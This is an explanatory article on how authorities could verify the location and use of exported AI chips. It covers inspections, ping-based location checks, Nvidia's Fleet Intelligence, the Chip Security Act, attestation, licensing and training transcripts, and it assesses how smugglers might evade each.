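For a given percentage of missing chips, the size of the site hardly affects the chance of detection, provided the site is much larger than the sample. Fifty-nine checks are about as likely to find a 5% loss from 100,000 chips as from 5,000. But a smuggler who wants a certain number of chips is harder to detect at a very large data centre, because the same theft is a smaller share of the total. Taking 1,000 chips leaves 20% missing at a site with 5,000 but only 1% missing at a site with 100,000.

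The formula assumes independent checks, but chips usually travel in servers of eight. If someone has removed whole servers, checking all eight chips in one server adds little to checking one of them, so the inspector should sample 59 servers rather than 59 chips. The inspector also has to choose the sample, preferably on arrival, from a list of everything that should be there, because an operator would naturally choose servers that are present.

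More importantly, the formula assumes that the inspector can recognise a missing chip. Suppose a warehouse should contain 1,000 servers, but its owner has sent 400 to China and replaced them with empty cases. An inspector who counts all 1,000 cases will find nothing wrong. Reading the serial numbers doesn't help if the owner has copied the labels, as prosecutors say happened with the dummy servers in the Super Micro case. But if the inspector switches on six servers at random and electronically verifies the identity of the chips inside, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one fake.

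Checking identity also stops an operator from showing the same servers at two sites, because the second inspector would find chips that already appear in the first inspector's records. It doesn't stop the operator from bringing the right chips back for the inspection. Only a surprise visit prevents this, and an inspector who needs a foreign government's permission to enter a building may not be able to make one.

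### How ping-based verification works

Ping-based location verification tries to avoid the visit. It relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply must have come from nearby. The process has five main steps:

1. A company or authority sets up a landmark, which is a trusted server in a known place, usually in or near a cluster of data centres.
2. The landmark sends the chip a challenge containing a new random number and starts a clock.
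3. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
4. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks that the signature belongs to that particular chip.
5. The landmark converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond. The signal has to reach the chip and return, so each millisecond of the round trip means at most 100 kilometres of distance. A reply after 3 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 300 kilometres of the landmark. It is probably much closer, since cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delays.

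The landmark can repeat the test many times and keep only the fastest reply. Network congestion can delay a reply but never makes one arrive too early, so the fastest reply gives the tightest limit on distance. The time the chip takes to produce its signature also loosens the limit, by 300 kilometres if signing takes 3 milliseconds. The landmark can safely subtract that time only if it is known that the chip can't sign any faster.

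### Telling Singapore from Shenzhen

Suppose a company buys chips for a data centre in Singapore, and the seller has a landmark on the same island. A chip in that data centre might reply in 2 milliseconds, which places it within 200 kilometres of the landmark. A reply from Shenzhen, in southern China, would take at least 26 milliseconds because the city is about 2,600 kilometres away. The 2-millisecond reply therefore rules out Shenzhen and the rest of mainland China.

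Now suppose the company has secretly moved the chip to Shenzhen. Its replies take, say, 40 milliseconds, because the cables follow an indirect route. That delay shows only that the chip is within 4,000 kilometres of the landmark, an area that includes both cities. The company has failed to show that the chip is in Singapore and has to explain why, although the delay doesn't prove that the chip is in China.

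The company could try leaving a decoy computer in Singapore to answer faster. The decoy can receive the challenge in under a millisecond, but it can't sign the random number without the chip's key. It has to forward the challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the answer, which again takes at least 26 milliseconds. The chip can't prepare its answer beforehand either, because nobody outside the landmark knows the number until the landmark sends it.

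The company can easily delay the reply, but that only makes the chip appear further from Singapore. It can't remove the delay caused by distance, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply is weak evidence, because the chip may be far away or the company may have held the reply back.

This asymmetry also shows which schemes are safe. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes combining distance estimates from several landmarks to work out where a chip is. That works reasonably well if nobody tampers with the replies, but a cheat can shift the estimate by delaying replies to some landmarks more than others. If a landmark in Hong Kong gets a slow reply, the chip may be far away, or it may be nearby and delaying its reply. IAPS separates the problem of finding a chip anywhere in the world from the easier one of confirming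 that it is not in a restricted country. For the easier problem, an authority can ignore slow replies and require a fast reply to a landmark in a permitted place.

Some cheats could have faster connections than the public internet. IAPS mentions dark fibre, which is unused cable that a company can rent for itself to avoid congestion and detours. This would deceive a verifier that estimated distances from typical internet speeds, but not one that used the speed of light in fibre, because that calculation already assumes a perfect cable. Radio signals through air are faster still, with each millisecond of round trip allowing a distance of up to about 150 kilometres. Even at that speed, a round trip between Shenzhen and Singapore would take at least 17 milliseconds.

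The margin for error is much smaller closer to China. The distances below are approximate, and the times assume a fibre connection and a landmark in the city.

| City where the chip should be | Distance to the nearest part of mainland China | A reply rules out mainland China if it takes less than |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1,950 km | 19 milliseconds |
| Bangkok | 830 km | 8 milliseconds |
| Taipei | 170 km | 1.7 milliseconds |

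A landmark in Taipei would probably have to be in the same data centre as the chips, or very near it. The method also can't distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor, which is across a narrow strait. That matters little if the authority permits both places, but quite a lot if an export licence specifies a particular building.

IAPS estimated that a software-only system for checking chips' locations would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, and thought that existing chips probably needed no new hardware. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which covers methods that an authority could introduce in about a year, reports that a basic version had worked on Nvidia's H100 by September 2026. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also rates the idea as highly feasible but allows two to four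 years. A treaty between rivals would presumably need a more secure system than an exporter would need to check its customers, which may explain some of the difference in timelines.

### What pings miss

A chip can respond to a ping only when it is switched on and connected, so pings reveal almost nothing about chips in a crate or a warehouse, where smugglers tend to divert them. In August 2025, Reuters reported that US officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments at high risk of diversion, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker follows the package, so it is no use after someone has unpacked the servers and discarded it.

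A holder can also disconnect a chip from the internet or block the landmark's messages. IAPS stresses that the method doesn't let anyone monitor a chip without its owner's cooperation. The owner uses it to prove a claim about the chip's location, so the authority needs a rule about what happens to owners who don't provide that proof.

Inspectors can still use a chip's silence as a lead, because silent chips are more likely to have been diverted. Suppose smugglers have diverted 1,000 of 100,000 registered chips and keep them all offline, and 5% of the other 99,000 are also silent because they are broken, in storage or on isolated networks. About one in six of the 5,950 silent chips would then be diverted, compared with one in a hundred of all registered chips. An inspector who asked holders to produce randomly selected silent chips would need 17 checks for a 95% chance of finding a diverted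 one, compared with 299 if the selection were from all registered chips.

Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, made much the same argument in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. He said that the Bureau of Industry and Security has "no idea" which chips abroad to investigate first, and that even knowing which country each chip is in would help it separate those that are probably fine from those that may not be. The benefit shrinks if many honest customers ignore the pings. If half of them did, a missing reply would be very weak evidence of smuggling.

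The most direct way to defeat a location check is to steal a chip's key. A company that has extracted the key can put it in an ordinary server in Singapore, which will then send fast, correctly signed replies while the chip works in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* warns that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. Key theft would be a modest problem if each chip took a skilled team a week, but far more serious if one flaw exposed every key in a product line. The paper proposes identifying chips by small physical differences in the hardware instead, and reports up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. It isn't clear yet whether this would work across hundreds of thousands of chips that age and run at different temperatures.

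Pings, like physical inspections, don't show who is using a chip, an objection raised in Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*. This is a good reason not to replace customer checks with location checks, but a weak argument against having location checks at all, since a chip that has disappeared from its data centre is a problem whoever the registered customers were.

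### Inspections and pings compared on cost

The Center's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare physical inspections with pings. For each scenario, they modelled each method's cost and how many diverted chips it was expected to detect. Pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario.

As a rough illustration, suppose a visit costs $5,000, including travel and the inspector's time. The $1 million that IAPS thought would pay for several years of pings would then buy 200 visits, each to one site on one day. The pings could reach every connected chip every hour. Inspections would be a better use of the money only if visits were extremely cheap or pings were very easy to fool.

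The number of scenarios makes the result look more certain than it is. Ten million runs can show that a conclusion holds when the researchers vary some assumptions, but every run shares the assumptions they left fixed. Much depends on how smugglers respond. A ping system that detects many chips in its first year might detect few in its third if smugglers have learned to extract keys or to buy through customers with good excuses for being offline. Feldgoise says the extra costs would deter some smuggling, but nobody can know how much.

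Pings may also miss chips that an inspector would find, which a measure of efficiency like chips per dollar doesn't show. The researchers say that pings have serious limitations, and recommend inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results. Avellar suggests a similar order, with pings first and a video or site inspection when something looks wrong. This seems sensible for the Bureau, which has very few inspectors and would do better to send them where a chip has stopped responding.

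Avellar names the Bureau, the exporter, and independent auditors accredited by the Bureau as candidates to run the checks. No accreditation system exists yet. The Bureau has a small budget and outdated technology, and the $450 million that the Trump administration requested for fiscal year 2027 would not entirely close the gap. That leaves the exporter, which runs the checks now.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

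Nvidia's location check began as an optional service for customers. Fleet Intelligence, introduced in 2025, lets data centre operators monitor the health and inventory of their chips, and Nvidia planned to offer it first for its Blackwell generation, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*.

Each of Nvidia's data centre processors leaves the factory with a digital certificate. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), a Vietnamese report based on an article in *The Register*, explains that the software collects readings such as power use, temperature, configuration and network delay. It sends these readings, signed with the chip's certificate, to an Nvidia server. Nvidia and the Bureau can then compare the results with the location on the export licence.

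How far a network delay measurement can be trusted depends on whose clock is used. If Nvidia's server times the reply, the customer can't make it arrive early. If the customer's machine measures the delay and the chip only signs the figure, the signature shows that the figure hasn't changed since it was signed, but not that it was correct. CafeF's account fits either arrangement.

Nvidia will require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI to use Fleet Intelligence, so that the Commerce Department can audit which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. CafeF describes the requirement as covering all such providers outside the United States. Nvidia introduced it on 30 November 2026, three days before Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee.

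Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 processors. This is a small part of the market, since the Commerce Department has approved about 880,000 less advanced American chips for Chinese buyers alone. Coverage should rise as the new requirement takes effect. But the requirement applies to one type of customer, so a smuggler may be able to avoid it by buying as another type, such as a manufacturer that says it wants the servers for its own research.

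The larger weakness is that the seller runs the check. Nvidia supplies the certificates, writes the software, operates the server and is presumably the first to see a suspicious result. It therefore has the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat. The conflict is milder because a customer who dislikes the check can't easily switch to an equally good supplier. Nvidia also has reason to fear the Bureau and Congress at the moment, though that may not last.

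The data could make Nvidia more careful, since it would be hard for the company to claim it didn't know about a diversion when its records showed that 2,000 of a customer's chips stopped replying in the same week. For the same reason, a seller without oversight might prefer not to collect the data, or to set a high threshold for alerts. An authority could deal with this by receiving the signed replies directly, instead of Nvidia's summary, and by running a few landmarks of its own. It could then repeat a random share of Nvidia's checks at very little cost.

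### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would replace voluntary checks with a legal duty. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster sponsored it in the House. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Cotton's version applied to advanced AI chips and the computers containing them, and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

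The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism, which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, would have to make it possible, "to the maximum extent practicable", to verify reliably whether someone had illegally diverted the chip. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, the bill does not require anything that would hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch. Opponents still argue that the checks could create a backdoor.

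The Act leaves the most important choice, how to check where chips are, to the Commerce Department. The options include facility inspections, statements by companies and pings, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Some of these prove much more than others. The Bureau already gets company statements in the form of end-use certificates, so the Act would change very little if the department accepted statements as enough.

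Inspections could also be weak. The committee's text refers to "periodic" audits, and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a holder who knows when inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment first. Rehman, who has no legal training, accepts that the word doesn't necessarily mean regular intervals. The department therefore could, and should, require random or short-notice visits when it writes the rule.

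The industry's main technical objection has become harder to defend. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could of course do it. Nvidia didn't respond when *MIT Technology Review* asked about this, so Foster's is the only account of the conversation. But at the end of November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would impose location checks on some of its own customers. Feasibility matters under the Act because the committee's text refers to techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment.

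Supporters have attached the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence legislation that Congress almost always passes. The Senate's version contained it by 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Kasanmascheff reported in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026) that the House had passed a version with no comparable chip provisions, so negotiators had to decide whether to keep the bill. The R Street Institute complains in *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) that this route has prevented proper debate.

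On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the defence package. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that the bill had changed little and that the full package could appear within days. As of early December the act was therefore likely to become law, but both chambers still had to pass the package and the president had to sign it. If he signed it that month and the committee's deadline survived, the department would have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

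Eastland describes the required mechanism as either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The inventory option deserves attention when the final text appears, because the Center's researchers rejected inventory tools as insecure. These tools use software on the holder's own network to list its chips, which is convenient but could also help a holder hide that it has sent some of them to Shenzhen.

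## Hardware that reports on itself

Remote attestation is meant to make a chip's report about itself hard for its holder to alter, unlike the output of an inventory tool. The chip uses a secret key that its owner cannot read to sign a statement about its identity and the software it started with, and a distant party checks the signature. Ping-based location checks already use a signature to show which chip replied. Attestation can also cover how the chip is set up and, with help from other hardware, some facts about the job it is running.

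### From factory key to signed report

Attestation relies on two standard cryptographic tools. A digital signature uses a pair of keys, a private one that creates the signature and a public one that anyone can use to check it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and the fingerprint changes completely if someone alters even one character of the file.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how this works on Nvidia's H100, because the company publishes only an outline. With the fresh challenge that attestation normally includes, the process has six main steps:

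1. During manufacture, the maker burns a unique private key into the chip. Nvidia's certificate system vouches that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.
2. When the chip starts up, a small program built permanently into it checks the signature on the next piece of firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) before letting it run. That piece then checks the next.
3. The chip hashes its firmware and settings. It mixes some of these hashes with its secret to produce a second key, which signs reports.
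4. The verifier, the party checking the chip, sends a new random number as a challenge.
5. The chip puts the number and the hashes into a report and signs it.
6. The verifier checks the signature, traces the certificates back to Nvidia, and asks an Nvidia service whether any of them has been withdrawn. It then compares the hashes with a list of approved values. If any hash doesn't match, the chip fails.

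Without the random number, an operator could save a good report on Monday, install different firmware on Tuesday and keep sending Monday's report for the rest of the year. So it matters who chooses the number and who checks it. IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), a draft from the body that sets internet standards, allows the party relying on the result to create the number, or to check it after the verifier has examined the report. An authority that distrusts both the operator and the verifier should create the number, check it, or do both.

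The route the report takes also matters. IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the general standard for attestation, describes two options. In the passport model, the data centre sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a result and shows it to whoever asks. In the background-check model, the data centre gives its evidence to the party that wants to rely on it, and that party passes it to a verifier of its own choosing. The passport model is more convenient, but a data centre could keep showing a result that is no longer true. The Bureau of Industry and Security would do better with background checks, or with passports that expire quickly.

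### What a valid report proves

A valid report proves that a chip with a key certified by Nvidia started up with approved firmware and replied after the verifier sent its challenge, provided that nobody has stolen the key. That is much more than an end-use certificate proves, but it leaves out most of what an export-control agency wants to know.

The hardware's report, like an operator's usage records, doesn't show what the work is for. A model that looks for security flaws may be helping someone fix or exploit them.

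The chip's signature also doesn't show that the inputs were accurate. Suppose an approved program adds up how much compute a data centre rents to restricted companies. If the customer list leaves out a tenant's Chinese parent company, the total will be wrong, but the chip will still give it a valid signature.

The authority also can't use these reports to detect machines that did not send one. If 10,000 chips send valid replies, the operator has at least 10,000, but it could have another 2,000 in the next building. To rule this out, the authority needs to learn the total from another source, such as sales records or an inspection.

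Finally, a matching hash shows that the chip loaded the approved version of the software, but that version may still have flaws. An attacker who exploits one after the chip has started may leave the start-up hashes unchanged.

### Proving facts about a job without seeing the data

Nvidia's report covers the AI chip's own firmware and settings. The customer's program starts on an ordinary processor, which prepares the data and sends the AI chip its instructions, so a report about the job has to cover that processor as well.

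Confidential computing lets hardware report on itself, although companies developed it to keep customers' data private. A bank that rents a server, for example, may not want the server's owner to read its data. Intel and AMD make processors that can run a customer's work in an encrypted virtual machine, a self-contained software computer whose memory the owner of the physical machine cannot read. The processor can sign a report of what the virtual machine loaded when it started. With the H100, Nvidia extended this protection to AI chips by encrypting the data sent between the processor and the AI chip.

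The same arrangement can reveal one fact about a job while keeping the rest private. For example, the November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, but the data centre mostly has to take the customer's word that a job is one. The customer and the Bureau could agree on a small program that checks whether a model can only rank items from a fixed catalogue. The customer would run this program and its model together in an encrypted virtual machine. The Bureau would receive a signed "yes" or "no", with a hash showing that the answer came from the agreed program. Neither the Bureau nor the data centre would see the model or the customer's data.

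Heim and colleagues noted that providers otherwise need direct access to a customer's code or data to verify details like this. Here an agreed program has that access, so no person needs it. Somebody still has to write a program that a dishonest customer can't fool, which may be very hard for any claim more complicated than this one.

The customer could also pass the test with one model and then run another. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that this approach makes records difficult to fake but doesn't stop anyone from using different software without the checks. It can verify how someone used the hardware but can't prevent misuse.

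Confidential computing also makes the data centre a less capable intermediary, because the operator can't read its customer's memory to look for signs of prohibited work. If the authority needs more than the operator's usual records, it has to decide in advance which facts the customer's software must report.

Newer chips offer better protection. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 leaves its own memory and its direct links to other AI chips unencrypted, while the next generation encrypts both. Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested eight of the newer B200 chips together in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Confidential computing reduced inference speed by about 1–3% in a well-configured system, but the loss could be 30–40% with standard software. Training speed fell by 10–13% because the chips have to encrypt the results they constantly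 exchange.

A 10% loss is substantial for a large developer. If it held at a larger scale, a company training on 1,000 chips would lose the equivalent of 100 of them, worth about $1.75 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which benefits from reporting a small loss, and they didn't test whether the protection is secure. They also used a single server, whereas developers train leading models on thousands of chips across many servers.

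Gu and colleagues examined security on a single H100. They found that the system encrypted the contents of commands to the chip but left some information about the commands exposed. They could not fully assess the paths that depend on Nvidia's closed software, so an authority would be relying on a system that outsiders can check only in part. They reported the problems they found to Nvidia.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

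*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposed hardware for checking and enforcing rules. A sealed enclosure would hold the AI chip and a simpler "guarantee processor". This processor would sit between the chip and the outside world, where it could examine the instructions and data passing in both directions and sign claims about them.

The guarantee processors on different chips could combine their records. If three chips contributed 4 × 10²⁰, 5 × 10²⁰ and 6 × 10²⁰ operations to a model, the processors could certify that the total was below 2 × 10²¹ without revealing the exact total. An authority could use a similar method to check much larger training runs.

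The enclosure protects the two processors from physical tampering. If the authority only wants to know what the chips have done, visible marks of tampering may be enough, because an inspector would find them later. A promise about future use needs more protection, since an owner who no longer cares about being caught could open the enclosure and keep using the chips. To prevent this, the enclosure would have to detect the intrusion, erase the secret keys and permanently disable the chip.

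The rules would be updatable. The guarantee processor might require a software update every three months and block the chip if the owner didn't install it. Each update would need signatures from parties named in advance, which could be the owner alone or a large majority of the states in a treaty.

An authority could then require chips to follow rules such as these:

- Stop a training run that would exceed a set number of operations.
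- Test a model at regular intervals during training, and stop if it passes a capability limit.
- Keep a trained model encrypted so that it runs only on approved devices with particular safeguards.
- Refuse to work outside a permitted area, using the timing of signals to a trusted server.

The rule on encrypted models is particularly useful, because a copied model would be worthless to someone who didn't have an approved device.

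Attestation and rules enforced by the chip affect different terms in the earlier condition under which evasion is worthwhile for an intermediary, G > p × (F + V). Attestation mainly raises p, the chance that the authority catches a violation. A rule enforced by the chip lowers G, the gain from evasion, because a diverted chip that won't run the prohibited job is worth less to the buyer. This should reduce the incentive to evade even for a shell company that has nothing to lose.

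David Dalrymple, a co-author, had originally imagined a more ambitious version of the proposal, in which chips would enforce internationally agreed rules automatically, without any authority needing to know who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least at first. A chip cannot detect malicious intent, and nobody should trust a new device without ever inspecting it. Inspections require a register of owners and locations.

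Some evasion would remain possible even if the hardware worked perfectly. A developer could train several models, each below the limit, and combine them into one system outside the protected chips. Petrie and colleagues expect this to add only modest capability and suggest setting the limits somewhat lower to allow for it. Chips without guarantee processors would also stay in use for years.

### Licences that expire

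Offline licensing is a simpler form of control. The chip works at full power only while it holds a valid licence, which is a file the authority signs for that particular chip. The owner must renew the licence before it expires. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because the owner can deliver the file by hand.

Petrie and colleagues argue that an expiring licence is the only reliable way to turn off a stolen chip, because whoever holds the chip controls what reaches it and could block a shutdown signal from the authority. Blocking the authority's messages would also block the licence renewal, so the chip would turn off when its licence expired.

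Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a version from the research organisation RAND in which a chip falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. The threshold in the November rule is exceeded with 758 working H100s, so a smuggler would need about 75,800 H100s with expired licences to get the same computing power.

The length of the licence determines how long a smuggler can use the chips before they stop working. If licences last 90 days and smugglers divert chips at random times, the chips will work for another 45 days on average. A 30-day licence reduces this to 15 days but leaves honest owners less time to deal with a delayed renewal. A fault in the licensing system could also disable chips that hospitals and banks rely on.

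A licence could instead allow a fixed number of operations. About 3 × 10²¹ would keep an H100 training for 90 days at 40% of its maximum speed. The chip would not need a trustworthy clock, and the authority would know the maximum total computation it had permitted. However, a stolen chip could keep working for years if it were used lightly.

Licensing doesn't detect smuggling, so the authority needs other evidence to decide which chips should be refused a licence, such as a failed location check or an inspector being unable to find the chip. If it renews every licence automatically, the system has no benefit and adds the risk of a breakdown.

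It also gives the authority a great deal of power over chips in other countries. Petrie and colleagues suggest letting unlicensed chips keep doing some basic work, for example in groups too small to train a dangerous model. They also suggest requiring signatures from several governments. Either change would make abuse harder, but if every signature counted separately, the second would let one government protect its own companies by refusing to withdraw a licence.

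### What exists and what needs new chips

Proposals for hardware controls often mix products already on sale with ideas that nobody has built. Ansari's feasibility taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. The table lists some of these ratings and what each mechanism would need, based partly on Petrie and Aarne.

| Mechanism | What it would need | Ansari's rating |
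|---|---|---|
| Attestation using commercial chips | Existing hardware, plus a verification service for the authority | Near-term |
| Proof about a customer's job | Checking software, and protection across large clusters | Research and development |
| Expiring licences | Possibly new firmware for a basic version, new chips for a secure one | Research and development |
| Guarantee processor and sealed enclosure | An added device or a new chip design | Research and development |
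| Training runs that need several parties' signatures | A system for managing keys and dealing with absent signatories | Speculative |

Most of the methods Ansari classes as deployable are familiar, such as cloud companies' records, power monitoring, physical inspections and export controls. The mechanisms a treaty would need most are among the least developed.

The rating for proof about a customer's job is based partly on Ansari's statement in April 2026 that confidential computing could not yet cover several AI chips at once. In June, Asad and Grunseid tested it on eight chips and found that it now works, which partly answers Ansari's objection. A cluster spread over hundreds of servers is still much harder to cover.

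A firmware update is the fastest way to add enforcement to chips that customers already own. Petrie and Aarne think one might make some existing chips require occasional authorisation. Only the maker can sign such an update, so a government would need the maker's cooperation. Owners would also have to install it, and they might reasonably decline because its main effect would be to let someone else turn off their chips.

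A separate device could add stronger checks without a new chip. Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the network card, which handles traffic between servers. Some buyers already get this card from another supplier. But an added device may be easier for an owner to disconnect than one built into the chip.

New chips offer the best protection but take the longest to put in place. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to change their designs, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace the old ones in leading AI work. If the makers began in January 2027, the changeover would finish between late 2030 and late 2034. By then, an authority may want rules that nobody has thought of yet, which is a good reason to make the rules on the chips updatable.

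Cost could also be an obstacle. Petrie and Aarne guess that companies might accept an increase of 1–2% in typical cases and 5% if regulation required it. The 10–13% cost of confidential training is well above this, so engineering work to lower it may matter as much as improving security.

### When the operator owns the machine

A bank that uses confidential computing wants its data kept secret, and the data centre that hosts it would lose customers if caught attacking its own machines. In export control, the operator and its customer may both want to deceive the authority. They have sole access to the machine, can take as long as they like, and may be willing to destroy a few chips to learn how to attack the rest.

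The IETF standard says that a verifier may trust a device on its own premises but not one that belongs to someone else, because physical possession makes more attacks possible. SecurityWeek reported that in 2025 researchers with physical access broke the attestation guarantees of leading Intel and AMD products, and of Nvidia AI chips that depend on them. Intel (2025) replied that physical attacks of this type remain outside the scope of its products' protections, and AMD took the same position.

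The makers' reply fairly describes what they sold, but it means an authority can't treat a signed report from current hardware as conclusive when a determined operator controls the building. Petrie and Aarne think such hardware may be good enough for domestic regulation, where a major effort to defeat it would be hard to hide, and could serve as a temporary measure between states.

How much this matters depends on the attacker. Ansari expects ordinary companies to look mainly for software flaws, which existing protections can address in principle. A well-funded criminal group could also physically attack a limited number of chips. A state could take chips apart in a specialised laboratory, but doing this to thousands one by one would be impractical, so it would do better to compromise the supply chain and put the same weakness into every chip.

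An authority can make attacks on individual chips less worthwhile by registering each key to one chip, because otherwise a smuggler could use one stolen key to make any number of machines look genuine. If each diverted chip brings in an extra $10,000, as in the earlier example, stealing a separate key for each chip would be profitable at $3,000 per key but not at $30,000. To enforce this, the authority would have to look for keys that appear in two places or account for more work than one chip could do.

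Seals, cameras and inspections can also help with chips already in use. Some Cold War seals turned out to be breakable, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be difficult to tamper with a large share of a data centre's chips without leaving a trace. The earlier sampling calculation applies here too, if inspectors can recognise signs of tampering.

Stronger enclosures exist for small security devices. IBM and Private Machines sell four products with the highest rating under the US government's standard, and nobody has publicly broken them, although someone broke an older IBM device. AI chips are harder to enclose because they produce far more heat and technicians need to replace faulty parts.

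### Who holds the root key

The certificates behind an H100's report end with a root certificate that Nvidia signed itself. Nvidia also runs the services that supply the approved hashes and list withdrawn certificates. Anyone with the root's private key could certify a fake chip as genuine, and anyone with the firmware signing key could approve firmware that skips a check.

An authority that uses attestation therefore relies less on the data centre and more on Nvidia. If it wants proof about a customer's job, it also has to trust Intel or AMD, whose processor protects the virtual machine. And it has to trust the factories that made the chips and handled their keys.

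This is probably a good exchange for the Bureau of Industry and Security, because it can demand records from Nvidia and fine it much more easily than it could hundreds of foreign data centres. But Nvidia profits when chips pass the test, so the Bureau should run its own verifier and receive the signed reports directly, as with location checks. It could also record each chip's public key when the chip leaves the factory, so that an imitation certified later would not be on its list. The Bureau would still need access to Nvidia's closed firmware to judge whether an approved version does what the company claims.

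Other governments may see the exchange differently. Malaysia might worry that Washington could pressure Nvidia to withdraw certificates from data centres there. In a treaty between the United States and China, neither side would probably accept the other's chip maker as the final source of trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems for checks built into AI chips, and warns that states might have to replace insecure chips. It suggests adding separate monitoring devices that both sides have examined.

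Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly selected chips. Another option is to run the same check on processors from three manufacturers and accept the majority's answer. Falsifying a result would then require at least two manufacturers to collude, so the states would have to choose manufacturers that were unlikely to answer to the same government.

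## Accounting for what the chips computed

An authority that doesn't trust an operator's chips can ask the operator to declare its work, then repeat some of that work on chips it does trust. It can also check whether the declared jobs account for all the operator's chip use. Most of the research assumes a treaty between states, where a government may be helping a company to cheat. A national regulator could use the same methods against less capable opponents.

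### Training transcripts

The idea of having chips record what they compute goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). A large model has too many weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to fit on one chip, so each chip holds a share. Under the paper's scheme, firmware would pause each chip at random moments, copy its share of the weights to the operator's storage and keep a hash of the copy. The moments have to be random because an operator who could predict the next copy could swap in the weights of a permitted model.

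The developer keeps a training transcript, which records the settings, the training data in order, and full copies of the weights at regular intervals (checkpoints). When an inspector finds a hash on a chip, the developer has to produce a transcript that leads to weights matching that hash. The inspector picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random and, for each pair, repeats the training from the earlier checkpoint on the recorded data. The result should be very close to the later checkpoint.

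The check relies on the weights depending on every setting and batch of data. A developer who trained on prohibited material can't easily invent a harmless history that produces the same weights. Faking only part of the history risks detection. Suppose a transcript has 100 segments and 10 are fake. An inspector who re-runs 5 segments has a 42% chance of finding a fake. Re-running 20 raises the chance to 90% but takes a fifth as much compute as the original training.

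A better fake would pass the check on every segment. Shavit adapted a method meant to settle disputes over who owned a model, and researchers have already fooled that method. A developer would be a stronger opponent, because it knows the true history and may be willing to spend more on the fake than on the training. Shavit suggests having developers start every run from weights generated by a known random process, so that they couldn't pass off one long run as several short ones. They would also commit to their data and settings before training. Committing to the data is difficult when a model learns from its own practice answers, since those don't exist yet, and developers now do much more training of this kind than they did in 2023. A provably secure version remains an open problem.

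Inspectors would need to check only a sample of chips, because a large run leaves hashes on many of them and finding one is enough. Shavit calculated that inspecting 771 chips a year from an owner of 100,000 H100s would give a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days. Covering 10 million faster chips worldwide would take about 232,000 inspections a year, or 232 inspectors checking 1,000 chips each. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021. Smaller runs take far more inspections to catch, about 24,300 a year for one the size of GPT-3 among 100,000 chips.

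### Making the chip-hours add up

A transcript can show that a declared run took place, but not that the operator ran nothing else. Baker and colleagues address this through compute accounting, in which the declared work has to explain nearly all the capacity of the operator's chips. The authority needs to establish four things:

- The operator did the work it declared.
- That work followed the rules.
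- The operator's known chips did no other substantial work.
- The operator has no large collection of hidden chips.

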